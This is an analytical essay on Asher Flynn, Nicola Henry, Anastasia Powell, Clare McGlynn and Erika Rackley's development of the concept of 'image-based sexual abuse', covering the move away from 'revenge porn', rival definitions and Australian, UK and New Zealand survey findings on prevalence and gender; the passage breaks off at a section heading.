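# Asher Flynn and the concept of image-based sexual abuse

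## How "revenge porn" came to be called image-based sexual abuse

Asher Flynn is a criminologist at Monash University in Melbourne who studies how people use technology to commit sexual and domestic abuse. Much of her research concerns image-based sexual abuse, which means creating or distributing nude or sexual images of a person without consent, or threatening to distribute them. She did most of that research with Nicola Henry and Anastasia Powell. Henry taught legal studies at La Trobe University when the three began working together and later moved to RMIT University, where Powell taught justice and legal studies.

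In 2015 most journalists and politicians called these acts "revenge porn" or "revenge pornography". Flynn, Henry and Powell objected to the name and at first preferred "image-based sexual exploitation". In 2016 they switched to "image-based sexual abuse". By then two British law professors, Clare McGlynn of Durham University and Erika Rackley of the University of Birmingham, had developed that phrase into a legal concept.

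### The three researchers and their projects

Henry and Powell came to the subject first. In 2010, Powell published an article on unauthorised sexual images and sexual assault. In 2015, Powell and Henry's *Digital Harassment and Abuse of Adult Australians* reported a survey of about 3,000 adults that covered sixteen kinds of online harassment. Three of these involved someone taking a nude or semi-nude image without permission, sending one on, or threatening to do so. Because Powell and Henry had not designed the survey around "revenge pornography", they could not tell from the answers who had shared the images or why. They identified this as a gap for later research.

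Flynn worked with them on a La Trobe pilot study of this question, while her other projects at the time dealt with guilty pleas and legal aid. Two larger grants followed, one from Australia's Criminology Research Council (2015 to 2017) and one from the Australian Research Council, starting in 2017. Henry led both, according to Monash University. Flynn has since led her own projects, including a study of sexualised deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered sexual images or videos of real people), which she began in 2023 with Powell and two other researchers.

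### What "revenge porn" meant

In its narrow sense, "revenge porn" meant a partner or ex-partner posting nude or intimate pictures or videos online without consent, as Powell and Henry explained in *More than revenge*, an article on the website of the Australian broadcaster SBS. They also noticed that the media and the public were slowly changing how they responded. People had often been blamed for taking such pictures, but now there were calls to hold those who posted them responsible.

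In late 2014, Victoria's parliament made it an offence to distribute, or threaten to distribute, an "intimate image", the usual legal term for the pictures these laws cover. By September 2015 the United Kingdom and 24 American states had also legislated, according to Swinburne University's *How making ‘revenge porn’ a federal crime would combat its rise* (2015), and US congresswoman Jackie Speier was about to introduce a federal bill.

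Some of the best-known cases of those years did not fit the story of the vengeful ex. Henry, Flynn and Powell (2019) describe two in *Responding to ‘revenge pornography’*. In 2014 thieves took hundreds of private pictures of celebrities from Apple's iCloud storage service, and traders shared them on social media. In June 2015 more than 400 nude images of women and girls from South Australia appeared on an American noticeboard site. Hackers had stolen some of the images, and partners and ex-partners had stolen others. People called these cases "revenge porn" too. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (*Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*), describe the label as a catch-all for many kinds of harm, although taken literally it fits only a small part of them.

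### September 2015: "image-based sexual exploitation"

On 4 September 2015, a New South Wales parliamentary committee examining remedies for serious invasions of privacy received *Submission to the NSW Standing Committee on Law and Justice* (Henry, Powell and Flynn, 2015). Before discussing the law, the three researchers called "revenge pornography" a media term and a misnomer. They then reviewed the replacements that scholars had already suggested: "non-consensual pornography", from the American law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks; "involuntary porn"; and "non-consensual sexting", for which they cited an article by Henry and Powell. They argued that these names still tend to direct attention to the victim's behaviour, such as whether she made the picture willingly, and away from what the perpetrator did. They preferred "image-based sexual exploitation".

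The public did not know the phrase, so the three used it interchangeably with "revenge pornography" throughout the submission, and in one recommendation they wrote "image-based sexual violation" instead. They had not yet settled the scope either. Every behaviour they listed involved an image that someone had put online. Taking a picture without consent and threatening to share one both came up in the surrounding discussion, but the three only later made them separate parts of the definition.

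The term did gain some support. The Sexual Assault Support Service told an Australian Senate committee inquiring into "revenge porn" that it preferred the name used by "Drs Henry, Powell and Flynn". According to the committee's 2016 report, other witnesses preferred "non-consensual sharing of intimate images", "non-consensual distribution of private sexual material" or "technologically facilitated sexual violence". The committee did not include "image-based sexual abuse" among the alternatives in its discussion of terminology, which suggests that few people in Australian policy circles were using that term yet.

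### October and November 2015: the phrase appears

By then it had already been in print. In the first days of October 2015 the *Sydney Morning Herald* ran a report by the journalist Cosima Marriner on calls to outlaw revenge porn. In a footnote to their 2017 article, McGlynn and Rackley identify this report as the first use of the term "image-based sexual abuse", without naming the person who used it. Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017), in *Not Just ‘Revenge Pornography’*, have a footnote on the same report, and there they attribute the term to Powell. (One footnote gives the date as 4 October and the other as 5 October.)

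The case for Powell as the source of the phrase therefore rests mainly on a citation that she and her co-authors made a year and a half later, but it is plausible. In HR Career's *Online abuse study shows high rate of harassment*, an undated news story about the 2015 survey, Powell speaks of "image-based sexual exploitation and abuse of adults". She was already using both nouns together, and either she or a reporter could easily have dropped "exploitation".

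McGlynn and Rackley took up the phrase within weeks, and two articles they wrote for *Holyrood*, a Scottish politics magazine, show roughly when. On 29 October, *More than just 'revenge porn'* (McGlynn and Rackley, 2015) still referred to "the misuse of private sexual images". On 18 November, *New law on 'revenge porn' is 'unlikely' to tackle hackers* (McGlynn and Rackley, 2015) called image-based sexual abuse "a far more accurate term than 'revenge porn'".

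McGlynn had given evidence the day before to the Justice Committee of the Scottish Parliament, and she and Rackley also used the new term in their written submission. The committee was considering a bill that would make it a crime to disclose an intimate photograph or film without consent, if the accused intended to cause fear, alarm or distress or was reckless about causing it. At the same hearing, a police officer said someone had hacked the computers of 25 women from a small area of Scotland and posted their intimate images. McGlynn and Rackley pointed out that the bill would probably not cover this case, since hackers generally want money or notoriety rather than to distress anyone in particular. They linked the name "revenge porn" to this problem, because legislators who have a vengeful ex in mind may write his motive into the offence. The committee accepted that "revenge porn" was a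 poor term, but recommended replacing it with "non-consensual sharing of intimate images".

### February 2016: the Melbourne conference

The British and Australian researchers met in Melbourne in February 2016. McGlynn gave a lecture at Monash University titled "More than just revenge porn: challenging image-based sexual abuse", as part of a conference called "More than Revenge". She and Rackley later listed the lecture as a step in developing the concept. Mary Anne Franks was a keynote speaker at the conference, according to the University of Miami's *Professor Mary Anne Franks Speaks on Revenge Porn and Domestic Violence* (2016).

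Henry and colleagues describe a national roundtable on law reform that was almost certainly the same event. About 70 invited people attended, including police, prosecutors, judges, government policy staff and workers from sexual assault services. McGlynn, Franks and the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy spoke about reform in their own countries. Flynn, Henry and Powell then led workshops with the audience, and used what they heard there to plan their interviews with police, lawyers and support workers.

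Speaking about the event in HR Career's *Revenge porn roundtable to inform reforms*, Flynn argued that federal law had not kept up with the ways people use technology to harass, and that only a mixture of legal and non-legal measures would change the culture. The story uses the phrase "revenge porn" throughout, and the organisers had kept "revenge pornography" in the conference's full title. People who disliked the phrase went on using it because it was the one audiences recognised, as McGlynn and Rackley admit they did in their own articles.

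### The change from "exploitation" to "abuse"

After the conference, Flynn, Henry and Powell still wrote of "image-based sexual exploitation" in *More than Revenge* (2016), a Monash report with the same main title as the conference. Henry explained the change of term most clearly in *Henry Responds to Dickson* (2016), a comment on a law student's article. She wrote that she, Powell and Flynn had started with "exploitation" but "after much deliberation" now preferred "image-based sexual abuse", the term McGlynn and Rackley had adopted. She soon used the new term in interviews too, including one with SBS in 2016.

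They had originally chosen "exploitation" to follow the language used for crimes against children. Many researchers and practitioners had stopped saying "child pornography" because they thought the term made records of a crime sound like a kind of entertainment. Powell had made this argument in an article with Marg Liddell in August 2015, three weeks before the New South Wales submission. "Image-based sexual exploitation" extended the same reasoning to adults. Henry and colleagues also thought the new term would help distinguish adults from minors, since "sexting" and "revenge pornography" are used for both.

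Henry noted that people who reject "child pornography" say either "child exploitation material" or "child abuse material", so the parallel doesn't settle whether "exploitation" or "abuse" is the better noun. The two groups needed other reasons to prefer "abuse", and they gave different ones. McGlynn and Rackley knew the Australian term and thought that "abuse" better conveyed the nature of the harm and matched what victims described. They also wanted a name that would place these acts among sexual offences in law and policy.

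Henry's reason was breadth. "Abuse", she wrote, takes in a whole array of behaviours, and she listed five:

- retribution within a relationship;
- sextortion, in which someone threatens to share images in order to get money, more images or sexual acts;
- voyeurism;
- "sexploitation", or trading in images for money;
- the recording of sexual assaults.

Her list suggests a problem with the earlier noun, "exploitation", although she did not spell it out. The list uses that word for only one type, in which somebody makes a profit. A man who films his flatmates in the shower and shows nobody the footage is abusing them, but he is not obviously exploiting them in that sense.

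### Who contributed what

Writers who associate the term with Flynn or her team are partly right. If the team's own footnote is correct, one of its members was the first to use the phrase in public. McGlynn and Rackley say they took the phrase from a news report, but they developed it into a concept by setting out what it covered, arguing for it over the alternatives and tying it to a theory of sexual violence. The Australians have not disputed this. Henry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the two British professors had been "at the forefront of changing the language", and in their 2019 report they presented their use of the term as following leading legal scholars. Nothing in these documents suggests that Flynn herself coined either name. She took part in the joint decision to adopt the second one and argued for it in public, for instance in Monash University's podcast *The Scarlet Letter*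 (2017).

The Australian team of Flynn, Henry and Powell made the concept measurable. McGlynn and Rackley had defined image-based sexual abuse as the non-consensual creation or distribution of private sexual images, or both. The team added threats and described "private sexual images" in terms that respondents could recognise, as pictures or videos in which the person was naked, had breasts or genitals showing, was having sex, or was showering or bathing. They also included upskirting and downblousing, which is photographing up a person's skirt or down their top without consent. In 2016 they used these definitions to survey 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49, filling the gap that Powell and Henry had found in their earlier data.

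They were less strict about the wording than about the definition. Their 2017 report used both "image-based abuse" and "image-based sexual abuse", and noted that government bodies such as Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online safety, were adopting the shorter term. Flynn and Henry's 2017 webinar for people who support victims of violence, *More than "Revenge Pornography"*, used the shorter term throughout.

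From August 2017 the two groups worked together formally. Henry, Flynn and Powell were the chief investigators on the Australian Research Council project, and McGlynn and Rackley joined as partner investigators along with the New Zealand psychologist Nicola Gavey. The main joint publication was *Image-based Sexual Abuse*, a book by Henry, McGlynn, Flynn, Kelly Johnson, Powell and Adrian Scott, which Routledge published in 2020 (Monash's catalogue dates it to 2021). They drew on surveys of more than 6,000 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and on more than 100 interviews with victims and professionals. They interpreted the results using the continuum of sexual violence, the sociologist Liz Kelly's idea that different forms of sexual violence are connected and should not be ranked in a fixed hierarchy. McGlynn and Rackley had relied on the same idea in 2017 when they argued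 for the name.

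## Why the name was rejected and what the new one covers

### The six objections

In their 2019 report, Henry and colleagues gave six reasons for dropping "revenge pornography":

1. Not everyone who shares a sexual image without consent wants revenge.
2. The term brings to mind ex-partners who share images, and leaves out people who take images without consent or threaten to share them.
3. It likens the images to commercial pornography, although many have very little in common with it.
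4. It plays down the harm, because it does not identify the act as abuse.
5. It suggests that the victim did something to provoke the perpetrator.
6. It draws attention to what the image shows and away from what the perpetrator did.

They thought the sixth was perhaps the most important. Flynn also ended with it when she gave much the same list in her Monash University podcast interview. (Monash dates the episode to 2017, but the host mentions a 2018 award, so it must be later.) Flynn said that people who hear "revenge pornography" think about the image and not "the abusive actions of the perpetrator". They ask why the victim had the photograph taken or trusted the person she sent it to.

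In the interview, Flynn explained victim-blaming slightly differently from the report. According to the report, the word "revenge" implies that the victim did something to provoke it. Flynn said that "pornography" leads people to assume the victim was "complicit in some way" in making the picture.

### Facts about the acts and claims about the words

The first two objections are factual and can be checked against cases. So is the third, as far as it concerns what the images look like. Some of the evidence on motives comes from *Shattering Lives and Myths*, the British report from the joint project that Henry led with Flynn and others. McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson interviewed 25 victims for it in 2018, and over half thought control was a main motive. Others spoke of showing off to friends, sexual gratification or a prank.

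These are victims' beliefs about why the perpetrators acted. Most of the women had been in a relationship with the perpetrator, so the popular view was more accurate about who does this than about why. Control and revenge are also hard to separate, since a man who posts pictures of a woman because she left him could be seeking either or both.

The last three objections are claims about how words affect people, and Henry and colleagues offered much less support for them. They cited nothing for the fourth, qualified the fifth with "arguably", and cited an earlier piece by Rackley and McGlynn for the sixth. They also argued that the language could deter victims from reporting and encourage other people to blame them.

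The British interviews do show how some victims feel about the name "revenge porn". Sonia called the term disgusting. Vicky accepted that the images were pornographic but asked, "do you really want pictures of your body being talked about as porn?" Lucy wanted "abuse" in the name because it felt like abuse to her. These reactions are a good reason not to use "revenge porn" when talking to victims, but they aren't evidence about whether a juror or police officer who hears the phrase will take the case less seriously.

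Some advocates believe such wording does have that effect. Yiota Souras, a child-protection advocate, told the American news site The 19th (2024) that calling sexual images "pornographic" affects how police, juries and doctors see the crime. She was talking about images of children, where the word wrongly implies that the child took part willingly.

Ten of the studies covered in *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a review of research on image-based sexual abuse, used the term "revenge porn" or "revenge pornography". The reviewers thought this might have pushed participants towards blaming victims, and asked for research on the influence of language. An experiment could test this by describing the same case to two groups under different names and comparing how much they blame the victim.

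Henry and colleagues' interviews with 52 professionals and advocates for the 2019 report give mixed support for the objections. Several interviewees said "revenge porn" while firmly taking the victim's side. Ashley, a victim support advocate, used the phrase and in the same answer listed money, fun and notoriety as motives. Louise, who did the same kind of work, said that "every bit of revenge porn" involves intent to cause harm, which is the assumption described in the first objection.

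### The rival names

The complaint about "pornography" also applies to "non-consensual pornography" and "involuntary porn", which only remove the word "revenge". In *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’*, McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton (2017) added that people might mistake "non-consensual pornography" for a genre in which performers act out non-consensual scenes. The term might also imply that all other pornography is consensual.

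They had reservations about "sexually explicit" because it might exclude a picture of a woman in her underwear, and about "intimate" because it might include pictures that are private but not sexual. They also had reservations about "image-based sexual violence", which someone from Dublin Women's Aid had suggested, because they worried that many people take "violence" to mean physical violence.

In 2018 the media researcher Sophie Maddocks compared the names that campaigners were using, which included "digital rape". She interviewed thirty activists, experts and scholars from twelve countries and found that they largely agreed about the problem despite using different terms. Specialists can therefore work together without a common name. But her interviewees already thought "revenge porn" was inadequate or had studied the alternatives, and the objections about blame and minimisation mostly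 concern people outside this group.

### Three behaviours and four types

Under the definition Henry and colleagues used, a person commits image-based sexual abuse by creating the images without consent, distributing them without consent or threatening to distribute them. A man who forwards a woman's picture without her consent has therefore committed abuse, even if she agreed to the picture being made and gave it to him willingly.

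The term "image-based sexual abuse" covers many kinds of images. A picture may come from a relationship, a hidden camera, a hacked account or a sexual assault, or someone may have pasted the victim's face onto a pornographic image. The victim may be only partly clothed, or on the toilet. Distribution includes sending a picture to one relative as well as posting it on a pornography site.

They also sorted the abuse into four types, using a typology from Powell and Henry's 2017 work: relationship retribution, sextortion, voyeurism and sexploitation. All four were on Henry's 2016 list, and "revenge porn" in the narrow sense belongs to relationship retribution. Two types are broader than their names suggest. Sextortion includes threats to share images that do not exist, and threats meant to stop the victim from doing something. Voyeurism includes upskirting and downblousing, and the motive may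 be sexual gratification or the power, enjoyment or entertainment of observing a person in a private act. They treat the fifth item on Henry's list, the recording of sexual assaults, as a kind of image rather than a separate type, which makes sense because people who film an assault can have any of these motives.

The four types are harder to defend than the three behaviours. A teenager who shows his friends an intimate picture of his girlfriend to impress them has distributed it without consent. But he isn't taking revenge, making threats or earning money, and "voyeurism" doesn't describe showing off well. The typology also sorts cases largely by the perpetrator's motive, although the researchers' first objection to "revenge porn" was that it assumes a motive. The typology may be useful for describing cases, but nobody needs it to decide whether something counts as image-based sexual abuse.

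### McGlynn and Rackley's definition

Unlike this definition, the one McGlynn and Rackley published in 2017 names only creation and distribution, not threats, and requires the image to be private.

The first difference is mostly one of drafting. McGlynn and Rackley discussed sextortion and the use of threats in abusive relationships, and in their article with Houghton they said the concept "encompasses creation, distribution and threats". Their later British report put threats into the definition itself, including threats to take or create an image as well as to share one. Still, the 2017 wording doesn't cover a man who threatens to post a picture his girlfriend gave him but never does, because he has neither created nor distributed anything without consent.

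The word "private" makes more difference. For McGlynn and Rackley, whether an image is private depends on what the person in it chose, not where she was. A naked selfie that a woman sends to her partner is private, and stays private if she also sends it to three other people, because she has not agreed to let everyone see it. An upskirt photograph taken on a train is also private. A photograph of a streaker is not private, because he chose to expose himself to whoever was there, and neither is a picture of a model who posed for a pornographic magazine.

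They defined "sexual" by the harm someone could do with the image. It must be possible to use the image against a person's sexual identity, dignity and autonomy. A picture of feet does not qualify, even if a stranger uses it for sexual purposes.

The Australian definition leaves out "private", so read literally it covers the photograph of the streaker, who is nude and may not have agreed to the picture. The professionals Henry and colleagues interviewed saw the need for a limit of this kind, and broadly agreed that the law should cover nude, semi-nude and sexual images where the person could reasonably expect privacy.

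Leaving out the word "private" helps in other cases too. Byline Times (2025) describes a woman who sold sexual images of herself and learned six months later that some were on a porn site without her consent. On McGlynn and Rackley's account, the images were still private if she sold them to particular buyers. If anyone could pay to see them, her case was closer to that of the magazine model, although McGlynn and Rackley also insist that consent to one use is not consent to another. The Australian wording covers her either way, because someone distributed nude or sexual images of her without her consent.

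### The continuum of sexual violence

McGlynn and Rackley connect these acts through the idea of a continuum, which they took from Liz Kelly. Her 1988 book *Surviving Sexual Violence* used the word in two senses: a series of events that pass into one another and are hard to tell apart, and a basic character that apparently different acts share.

The experience of Frances, one of the women in the British interviews, fits the first sense because it is hard to say at which of her partner's requests the abuse began. He asked for a picture while he was away for work, and his requests gradually became more sexual. Then he began telling her what to wear and do in the pictures, and mentioned that he was with "the boys", so she did not know who was looking. Later he wanted to film them having sex, and she agreed because she was afraid he would hit her.

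For the second sense, McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton named five common features:

- the images are sexual;
- most victims are women and most perpetrators are men;
- the harassment and abuse are themselves sexualised;
- the harm violates rights to dignity, sexual autonomy and sexual expression;
- the public, the law and policymakers play it down.

The second and fifth describe the general pattern, and an individual case does not have to meet them. One of the article's examples is Tyler Clementi, an American student whose roommate secretly filmed him with another man in 2010 and streamed the video.

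McGlynn and colleagues argued that image-based sexual abuse as a whole belongs on a continuum with other sexual violence. The British government had refused to treat "revenge porn" as sexual offending because the offence required no sexual contact, intent or gratification. McGlynn and colleagues replied that indecent exposure and grooming require no contact either, and that many rapists are motivated by power or anger. This answers the government's stated reason well, but it does not by itself show that every act under the new name is a sexual offence. They relied on their account of the harm, and on victims who described what happened to them as a sexual assault, to support that claim.

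### An example: the nurse and the anaesthetised patient

The term "revenge porn" can miss cases like one in New South Wales in July 2015, in which a nurse took an explicit photograph of an anaesthetised woman's genitals and then distributed it. Police could not charge the nurse because the offence available at the time required filming for sexual arousal or gratification, and nobody thought that was her purpose. Henry and colleagues used the case to criticise motive requirements in law.

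The popular name fits this case no better. The nurse was not the patient's former partner, and Henry and colleagues mention no grudge. The word "pornography" does not bring to mind a patient on an operating table. If the nurse had kept the picture to herself, "revenge porn" in its usual sense would not apply at all, because the term refers to sharing images.

The new definition clearly covers what the nurse did, whatever her motive. She committed two of its three behaviours by creating a nude image without consent, since an unconscious patient cannot consent, and then distributing it. McGlynn and Rackley's definition also covers the case, because the patient had not chosen to show herself to anyone outside her treatment, and a picture of her genitals can damage her sexual dignity even if nobody finds it arousing.

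This case is harder to place among the four types. Voyeurism is the closest, but only in its wider sense of power, enjoyment or entertainment, and being unconscious in hospital does not fit the term "private act" well.

### Does "sexual" leave out too much?

For some Muslim women, a photograph without a hijab can be as humiliating as a nude one is for other people. Amal and Nabila, whom Henry and colleagues interviewed as representatives of culturally and linguistically diverse communities, said that in some cultures "no hijab is naked" and that the law should account for this.

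Most of the 52 interviewees were sympathetic but opposed putting such images into these laws at that time. Donna, a victim support advocate, pointed out that a woman might display a picture of herself without a headscarf at home, but would not put a naked one on the mantelpiece. Kate, a legal expert who had discussed the issue with many Muslim women, thought the embarrassment was "quite equivalent", but she worried about where the law would stop. A colleague had argued that if cultural shame counts, an ex-partner who posts unflattering photographs should be guilty too. Kate thought legislators would never accept that, and that campaigners were still struggling to get sexual images covered. Another interviewee suggested using discrimination or vilification law instead.

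McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton also mentioned the headscarf, in a footnote. They accepted that sharing a private, non-sexual image can be just as distressing, but kept "sexual" because they wanted to name a specific harm to women's sexual autonomy.

That reply works only if the line depends on the kind of harm, not its severity. The Social Science Research Council's research review *Image-Based Abuse* describes a 2011 video in which four girls in a Pakistani village sang while a boy danced. Someone circulated it without their consent, and relatives murdered three of the girls. Few of the sexual images in this literature have had worse consequences.

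Donna's test also has a weakness, because what most people would be ashamed to display varies between cultures. The Australian researchers already count pictures of someone on the toilet, which are not sexual in the ordinary sense. They are therefore using a widely shared idea of bodily exposure, and it excludes pictures of a woman without her hijab partly because fewer Australians see that as exposure.

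The Social Science Research Council review avoids the difficulty by using two terms. "Image-based abuse" means creating or distributing any private image without consent, and "image-based sexual abuse" means the sexual forms of it. Flynn's team, however, sometimes uses the shorter term for the sexual acts alone.

### Is privacy a better frame?

One way to cover both nude photographs and photographs of a woman without her hijab is to treat taking or sharing them without consent as an invasion of privacy. Ireland's Law Reform Commission took a similar view in 2016, when it rejected the idea that "revenge porn" and upskirting are sexual offences and emphasised the breach of privacy.

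McGlynn and colleagues agreed that these acts are serious breaches of privacy, but objected that calling them that hides what is sexual and gendered about them. Publishing a woman's medical records also invades her privacy, but it doesn't expose her body and is unlikely to lead strangers to send her rape threats.

Privacy is a poor explanation of what is wrong with altered images. When someone puts a woman's face from a public profile picture onto a pornographic video, he reveals no private fact about her. McGlynn and colleagues argued that the edited picture becomes "private" because she has lost the freedom to choose how to present her sexual self. But that argument is about sexual autonomy, which suggests that autonomy, not privacy, explains the wrong. In the case of the woman pictured without her hijab, privacy explains the wrong more easily than the word "sexual" does.

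### Do unsolicited genital images count?

In an encyclopedia article on image-based sexual abuse, Hall, Hearn and Lewis (2023) include cyberflashing, which means sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals. This fits poorly with their description of these forms of abuse as distributing images "of someone else", since a man who cyberflashes usually sends a picture of himself. They also list sex trafficking and online pornography as forms of image-based sexual abuse, which makes the term too broad to refer to a particular wrong.

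Other researchers have included cyberflashing more carefully. Dublin City University's *The Gendered Experiences of Image-based Sexual Abuse* lists unwanted sexual images as a separate behaviour, along with pressuring someone to send images. McGlynn, who helped develop the concept, went beyond her 2017 definition in a 2021 submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly, which put cyberflashing under image-based sexual abuse and recommended a specific offence for it.

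There is a reasonable case for doing so, since the recipient has not consented, the image is sexual, and the act resembles indecent exposure, a comparison McGlynn and colleagues had already made. But the wrong is different, because the victim of cyberflashing has to see someone else's body, while the patient in New South Wales lost control over who saw hers. Removing the picture from the internet would help the patient, but it would not help someone who has already opened a cyberflashing message.

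Ringrose, Milne and colleagues (2022) held 37 focus groups with 206 people aged 11 to 19 in England and Toronto. They used "image-based sexual harassment" for unsolicited penis pictures and unwanted requests for nudes, and reserved "image-based sexual abuse" for a second category. Fido, Rushton and colleagues (2024), in *Judgement Differences of Types of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, combined both nouns in one umbrella term and compared how people judge unsolicited sending and non-consensual sharing. The combined term keeps the link between the acts without changing what "abuse" means in the earlier definitions, and it fits the three behaviours better than adding a fourth would.

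### One name for unequal acts

Even without cyberflashing, the name covers both a photograph taken down a stranger's top and a video of a rape. Some of the legal experts and academics Henry and colleagues interviewed worried about "diluting" the law by covering too many kinds of image.

McGlynn and Rackley replied that the concept groups these acts so that people can examine them together, and that not all of them need to be crimes. They also accepted that the person who first posts an image, the people who forward it and the company that hosts it may not be equally to blame. Kelly's continuum rules out ranking one type of act as always worse than another, but it doesn't imply that all the acts do equal harm.

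Altered images show why they resisted a ranking. If a woman's employer believes a faked picture, she may lose her job just as she might over a real one. A British minister, however, said that faked pictures could not do as much harm as pictures of real events, and three of the 52 Australian interviewees opposed including them for much the same reason.

The reply is convincing as an account of the concept, but it leaves a practical problem with statistics. The total number of people who have experienced "image-based sexual abuse" doesn't show how many had a stranger photograph their cleavage and how many had a former partner post a sex video.

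## What the surveys and interviews found about gender and deepfakes

In their 2016 survey, Henry and colleagues asked separately about making nude or sexual images of someone without consent, sharing them, and threatening to share them. Of the 4,274 Australians who answered, 23% had experienced at least one of the three since turning 16. Twenty percent said that someone had taken such an image of them, 11% that someone had shared one, and 9% that someone had threatened to share one. One in ten women said that someone had photographed down her top, and one in twenty up her skirt.

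Research Now, an online survey company, recruited the respondents from people who had agreed to receive survey invitations. The researchers set quotas so that the sample roughly matched the population by gender, age and sexuality, but the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample of Australians.

### Women and men in the 2016 survey

Women and men reported experiencing image-based sexual abuse at almost the same rate, 22% and 23%. Henry and colleagues found differences in who had abused them and what the abuse was like.

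Most victims (54%) said the perpetrator was male, while 33% said female and 13% named a mixed group or did not know. Men were also more likely than women to say they had committed at least one form of the abuse (13.7% compared with 7.4%), either because more of them had done it or because they were more willing to admit it. People who admitted distributing an image reported female and male victims at similar rates (37% and 35%).

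Female victims were more likely than male victims to name a partner or ex-partner as the perpetrator (39% compared with 30%). The gap was wider for threats (38% compared with 23%). Strangers had taken images of 12% of female victims and 5% of male victims, which probably reflects upskirting and downblousing.

Women were also more likely than men to fear for their safety. Among people who had received threats, 50% of women and 42% of men were very or extremely fearful. The figures were 32% and 23% for images taken without consent, and 40% and 36% for distributed images.

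More men than women had sent sexual pictures of themselves (50% against 42%), and men more often sent them to people they had only just met. Women were therefore more careful, but they were no safer. Of those who had willingly sent pictures, 37% had been victims, compared with 10% of those who had not. Never sending a picture doesn't guarantee safety, because someone else can take one.

### Which groups reported the most abuse

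The gaps between other groups were much larger than the gap between women and men. Half of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents had been victims, compared with 22% of other respondents. The rate was 56% among people who needed help with daily activities, movement or communication, and 18% among people who did not. It was 36% among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 21% among heterosexual respondents. Gay and bisexual men reported slightly more victimisation than lesbian and bisexual women.

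Henry and colleagues concluded that image-based sexual abuse was "far from just a gendered issue" and that researchers should look at how gender combines with race, sexuality and disability. The figures support this conclusion, although some groups were small. Only 133 respondents were Indigenous, so the true rate for Indigenous people could easily be several points above or below 50%.

### The 2019 survey and the reported rise

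In 2019 the team repeated the survey with 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Powell, Scott and colleagues report in *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse* that 35.2% of respondents in Australia, and 39% in each of the other two countries, had experienced at least one form of this abuse. When the researchers held other characteristics constant, people who needed help with movement or communication had 2.6 times the odds of having been victims, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people had 1.6 times the odds. Race and ethnicity made no clear difference, but the researchers had grouped Indigenous people with all other ethnic minorities, so this does not overturn the 2016 result for Indigenous Australians.

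RMIT University reported in *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse* (2020) that one in three Australians had been victims of this abuse, up from one in five in 2016, and that the share who admitted to committing it had risen from one in ten to one in six.

The wider age range does not explain the increase. Older people report less abuse, so adding people aged 50 to 64 should have lowered the 2019 rate. Other changes could have raised it:

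- A different company, Qualtrics, recruited the 2019 sample from its own volunteers.
- The 2019 definition included digitally altered images. In 2016 the researchers had asked about these in a separate part of the survey, and did not list them among the images behind the 23%.
- People who needed help with movement or communication made up 22% of the three-country sample but only 13% of the 2016 one. This can explain only two or three points of the increase, because the rate also rose among everyone else.

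The team's earlier surveys show how much the results depend on the questions. In Powell and Henry's 2014 survey of online harassment, 10.7% of Australians said someone had taken a nude or semi-nude image of them without permission. In the 2016 survey, 20% said so, while the share who said such an image had been distributed barely changed. The 2014 survey had one question about taking images, but the 2016 survey described several kinds of image, which probably reminded people of more incidents.

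Both the 2016 and the 2019 survey asked about any abuse since the age of 16, and a lifetime rate normally changes slowly. For it to rise from 23% to 35% in three years, about one in six people who had never been victims would have had to become victims in that time. Some of the rise may be real, but it is impossible to tell from these two surveys how much. Powell pointed out in the release that people were not sending more consensual pictures than before, which counts against the idea that the new sample simply took more risks online.

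### Why surveys disagree about gender

In 2019 women and men again reported similar overall rates (38% and 37%), but more men than women said someone had distributed their image. A 2017 survey that the team helped run for the eSafety Commissioner had found that more women than men reported this. It used a probability sample of 4,122 Australians aged 15 to 76, selected at random rather than recruited from volunteers. It measured only distribution, so all three surveys can be compared only on that behaviour.

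| Survey | Sample | Women whose image someone distributed | Men whose image someone distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Australia | Volunteers, 16 to 49 | 9% | 12% |
| 2017, Australia (eSafety) | Random, 15 to 76 | 15% | 7% |
| 2019, three countries | Volunteers, 16 to 64 | 18% | 24% |

Henry and colleagues took the 2017 survey as support for their own because both found that about 11% of Australians had had an image distributed. But the split between women and men was reversed, and they accepted that this difference showed why representative surveys are needed. For this one behaviour, the random sample is better evidence about Australians in general, and it suggests that women are about twice as likely as men to be victims.

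The 2019 data may help explain why men report more abuse than women among volunteers. In that survey, 17% of men and 11% of women said they had experienced all three forms. Without these people, distribution was about equally common among men and women (roughly 7% each), and threats were more common among women. Some of the men who reported all three forms may have suffered repeated abuse, while others may have answered "yes" to every question regardless of their experience. The same doubt applies to the finding that 94% of people who admitted making threats had also been victims.

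The eSafety result left out taking images and threatening to share them, so it doesn't show whether those behaviours differ by gender. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about a wider range of behaviours. Women and men reported similar rates, but women reported greater harm.

### What happened alongside the abuse

Powell and colleagues asked victims about their most significant experience, and the answers resemble those from 2016. Women were more likely than men to say that the same perpetrator had also tried to control them (22% versus 15%), physically harmed them (10% versus 6%) or made them afraid for their safety (12% versus 5%). Men were more likely to report further image-based abuse by the same person. But only 957 of the 2,306 victims answered these questions, and they may differ from those who did not.

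The size of the gender gap also depends on the wording of the question. When asked whether the abuse had made them worry about their safety, 80% of female victims and 74% of male victims said yes. The release's statement that women were "more than twice as likely" to be fearful fits the narrower question about fear of the perpetrator.

In Powell and colleagues' results, 50% of male victims named a woman as the perpetrator and 43% named a man. Among female victims, 77% named a man and 21% named a woman. The figures for male victims don't quite support the statement in the paper's discussion that men were most often victimised by other men.

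They interpreted the pattern using Kelly's continuum and a later version by Karen Boyle, who argues that there are several continua, which can cross. On this view, image-based sexual abuse is most clearly gendered where it overlaps with partner abuse and other sexual violence. This fits the data better than treating all of it as men's violence against women or treating gender as irrelevant. The total includes both a prank between male friends and a threat from a controlling husband, but only the threat looks like part of a familiar pattern of violence against women.

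### What people do not know and what distress can show

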